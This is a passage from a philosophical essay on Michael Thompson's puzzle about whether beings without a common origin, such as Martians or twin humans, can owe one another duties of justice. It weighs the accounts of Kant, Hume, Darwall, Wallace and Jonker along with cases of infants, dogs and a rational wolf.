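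We can reasonably trust the lesson of history more than an intuition about science fiction. But if the lesson was that nobody may sacrifice a being with a life and will of its own for the benefit of others, it applies to Martians too. We can test this with a Martian version of Sylvia's case, in which five Martians need new organs and a sixth is healthy. A surgeon moved only by concern for the Martians' welfare would have a reason to cut up the sixth. If we object to this just as we object to killing Sylvia, kindness is not enough for Martians either.

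Twin Earth makes the problem worse. Its people have the same bodies, fears and moral beliefs as we do, but Thompson counts them as "twin humans" with a life form of their own because they have no common origin with us. Suppose a thief robs a twin human just after she arrives on Earth. If justice depends on a shared life form, he has not wronged her, but he would have wronged a human woman if he had robbed her instead. The thief cannot tell the two women apart, and both would make the same complaint. It is hard to believe that their ancestry decides whose complaint is justified.

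Kant's view covers every being that reasons about what to do, so it includes Martians and twin humans. But beings can become reasoners independently, just as vision has evolved several times on Earth. Some might never develop an idea of owing anything, and if others did, any match with our idea would be a coincidence. We could limit justice to reasoners who have some idea or other of owing, but then they would be like the Lombards and Schlombards. We could instead limit it to those who have our idea, but a follower of Hume would say that these are the members of our practice, and a follower of Aristotle would say that they are human beings.

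On Thompson's reading, Kant answered that one law of reason is at work in every reasoner, however distant, so the match would be no accident. If some Martians showed no sense of what they owed to others, we would, on this view, have to conclude that something was blocking it and try to bring it out. Thompson says he has nothing to set against this except "a mild naturalism", but he thinks it is a problem for modern Kantians who want to keep Kant's morality and drop his metaphysics. Hume's view seems immoral to him, Aristotle's incomplete and Kant's hard to believe, so he leaves the question as a puzzle.

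### Whether a common origin is necessary

Thompson's puzzle depends on the fifth step, and there is reason to doubt it. Two things can match for a reason other than accident or a common source. An octopus's eye and a human eye both have a lens that focuses light on a retina, although our last common ancestor probably had only simple light-sensitive spots. The eyes are alike because a lens solves the same problem for both animals. If Martians could injure one another, had to share things and relied on one another's word, we would expect them to develop an idea of owing for much the same reasons we did. Hume's conditions would then help explain how strangers could understand each other's complaints.

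Thompson can reply that this explains only why the ideas are alike. The Lombards and Schlombards might have developed similar laws because they had similar problems, and they would still have had two separate systems of law. This is a good reply if moral duties are like legal ones. But thoughts with separate origins can sometimes be about exactly the same thing. If mathematicians on Earth and on Mars each prove that seven is a prime number, they have proved the same theorem, though neither learned it from the other. It matters whose law a contract falls under because Lombard law exists only as long as the Lombards maintain it, whereas seven is prime regardless of what anyone does.

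So we need to know whether what we owe one another is local, like a contract, or universal, like a theorem. If G. A. Cohen is right that basic principles do not depend on facts, at least some of it is universal. Thompson says that assuming there is only one moral way of owing begs the question against Hume and Aristotle. But assuming there are many equally begs the question against Kant. The example of the contract in the Alps doesn't settle this, because all sides agree that laws of contract are local.

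On Wedgwood's view, a concept's role makes it the concept it is, which also suggests that concepts with different origins can be the same. A Martian might treat a debt as a reason to pay, expect a complaint if she does not, and consider herself free once her creditor releases her. If that role is what makes a concept the concept of owing, she has our concept, wherever she got it. This would not show that she owed us anything, but it would remove one reason to think she could not.

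### Darwall, Wallace and Jonker

Several philosophers have tried to base directed duties on relations between persons as such, without appealing to a common practice or species. Schaab (2022), in *Moral Obligation*, describes two such accounts. One is Stephen Darwall's, which starts from the demands people make on each other. If you tell me to get off your foot, you inform me that your foot hurts, but you also assume that you have the authority to make this demand and that I can recognise your authority and act on it. In an interview, 3:AM's *From the Second Person*, Darwall says that we presuppose a shared basic authority to make claims on one another and hold one another accountable.

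If this authority belongs to any free and rational agent, a Martian has it as soon as she lands. Suppose we start digging up the ground around her ship, she tells us to stop, and we offer excuses. Both sides are behaving as if each could have a claim on the other. But that presupposition could be false, as it was when the Lombard and the Schlombard both presupposed that they were under one law. Darwall therefore needs an argument that beings who make demands are not making the same kind of mistake.

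Another difficulty arises if we shoot the Martian before she can speak. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* finds something like a paradox in two of Darwall's claims, that addressing a demand to someone gives him a reason he would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation works this way. If our reason not to shoot came from her demand, it is hard to see what reason we had while she was silent. Darwall can reply that she already had the authority to make the demand but no time to use it. That is plausible, but it means that her authority, rather than any actual demand, explains our duty.

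Darwall also thinks that obligation includes more than directed duties. In *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, he connects wronging someone with being accountable to that person, and simply doing wrong with being accountable to the moral community. Some critics object that, on his account, duties that seem owed to a particular person get their force from the community. This raises the question of whether the Martian belongs to that community. If every being that can answer for its conduct is a member, she does, but Thompson would ask what makes such scattered beings one community.

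R. Jay Wallace gives the other account. In *Recently Published Book Spotlight The Moral Nexus* (Blog of the APA, 2019), a summary of his book, he considers the worry that one person can have a claim on another only if they have already had dealings with each other. He thinks it plausible that morality first emerged in families and tribes, where people had to deal with one another repeatedly, but he does not conclude that it applies only there. If I tread on a stranger's foot, I wrong her, although we have never met. Kumar's review of the book, also titled *The Moral Nexus* (2020), describes morality on this view as working out how to behave if we are to relate to one another as equals.

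Wallace can therefore accept that the idea of a moral claim began in families and tribes but deny that such claims hold only within them. The stranger has a claim on me because it is her foot and she would have good reason to resent what I did. A Martian with feet would have the same reason. Thompson could still ask whether the Martian's resentment and my guilt concern the same relation. But this question is less urgent on Wallace's approach, because the Martian's claim depends on the reasons she has, not on where her idea of a claim came from.

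Matthias Haase has also written about the puzzle. Philosophie.ch's *Matthias Haase* lists his "For Oneself and Toward Another: The Puzzle about Recognition" (2014) and a 2017 essay in German on Thompson's naturalism. Recognition was a central idea for the German philosopher J. G. Fichte, whom Thompson quotes as saying that the concept of an individual is never mine alone but "mine and his, his and mine". This suggests another way to avoid the fifth step. Perhaps two beings come to share the thought when they first treat each other as able to make claims, without any older source. A human and a Martian could then owe each other things from their first conversation, but this would not explain how we could have wronged the Martian we shot before she spoke.

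*In Defense of Directed Duties* (Jonker 2017) begins with the question of why we owe a particular duty to one person and not to another. On this account, I owe my duty to the person whose possible complaint justifies it. If I promise to help Stephanie move house, she has an interest in being able to count on me, so I owe the help to her and not to a bystander. If I let her down, I should apologise to her, and only she can forgive me. This matters because people care both how their lives go and whether others take their interests seriously, and an apology can repair a failure to do so. Jonker argues that corporations lack this interest in recognition, so we can owe them legal duties but not moral ones.

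A Martian who minded how we regarded her would have this interest, whatever her ancestry, and a being that needed nothing might have it too. Athena would mind if the judges in her contest with Poseidon ignored her, but Aristotle's gods, who only contemplate, presumably would not. If Jonker is right, we can owe something only to beings that are able to care about how they are treated, but they need not lack anything or depend on us for help.

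### Infants, dogs and the rational wolf

A newborn has no idea of owing, yet we can plainly wrong her. Thompson can explain this because his second step requires only that the ability to grasp directed duties be typical of the beings those duties connect. A baby belongs to a kind that typically develops this ability. So does a child who will never develop it because of a disability. Jonker's account has more difficulty, because a newborn does not yet care how others regard her. Pointing out that she will one day does not help with a baby who lives for only a week.

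Dogs are in the opposite position. They don't typically develop the idea of a duty, so on Thompson's account we can't wrong them, although starving a dog would still be cruel. On Raz's definition, a dog could have a right to be fed if dogs are the sort of being that can have rights, since a dog's well-being seems to be a good enough reason to feed it. Jonker asks whether I can *owe* it to my dog to take it to the vet. Ordinary judgements are mixed. Many people who would never kill Sylvia to save five others would put down one dog to stop an infection that would kill five, which suggests that they think of their duties concerning dogs somewhat differently from their duties to Sylvia. But many of the same people would say that a man who beats his dog wrongs it.

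McDowell's rational wolf is a harder case for Thompson. He can reason, and we can suppose that he also learns to make promises and to resent it when others break theirs, but wolves typically do none of this. If membership of a kind decides who can be wronged, a shepherd who tricked the wolf would not wrong him, but we could wrong the shepherd's baby, who does not understand promises at all. The best response is probably that a being can have a claim on us either because it belongs to a kind that typically understands claims or because it understands them itself. But accepting the second ground means giving up the requirement of a common source, unless the wolf learned what he knows from us.

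### A practice built between species

Thompson does allow one way for humans and Martians to become able to wrong each other. A practice, unlike a life form, can include members of more than one species, and if humans and Martians came to share one, "something in the nature of a Humean justice" might bind them. It could not bind them at their first meeting, because they would not yet share a practice.

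Suppose humans begin bringing salt to a crater to trade for the Martians' metal. At first, each side follows its own rules about when a deal is final, so they often quarrel. They correct each other, and after some years they have a common way of sealing a bargain and a mixed jury to settle disputes. Their children learn the rules from traders of both species. When a human thinks "I owe her salt" and a Martian thinks "he owes me salt", their thoughts have a common source, as the thoughts of a Roman and a Greek did under the general law of the empire.

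Need and power affect whether such a practice begins. If the humans had plenty of metal, or could take the Martians' metal without risk, they might never trade. The Martians would then have no claim in justice, because the stronger side had no use for an agreement. Critics found the same result hard to accept in Hume's treatment of creatures too weak to resist us.

The practice would also leave out any Martian who had no part in it. Suppose a human trader cheats a Martian trader, then robs a Martian hermit who has never heard of the crater. If the practice is the only source of justice between the species, he wrongs the trader but not the hermit. Thompson himself makes this objection to Hume, using a foreigner instead of a Martian.

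Hume's rowers show that a practice can grow from self-interest, without anyone thinking that they owe anything to anyone. So the two species could have begun to trade on the first day at the crater simply because each expected to gain. On that view, a trader who took the Martian's metal and ran off with the salt as well would have disappointed her expectations but not wronged her. But if she had handed over the metal because he had made signs that the salt would follow, she would probably think that he had cheated her, not just that she had made a bad prediction, and he would know what she meant.
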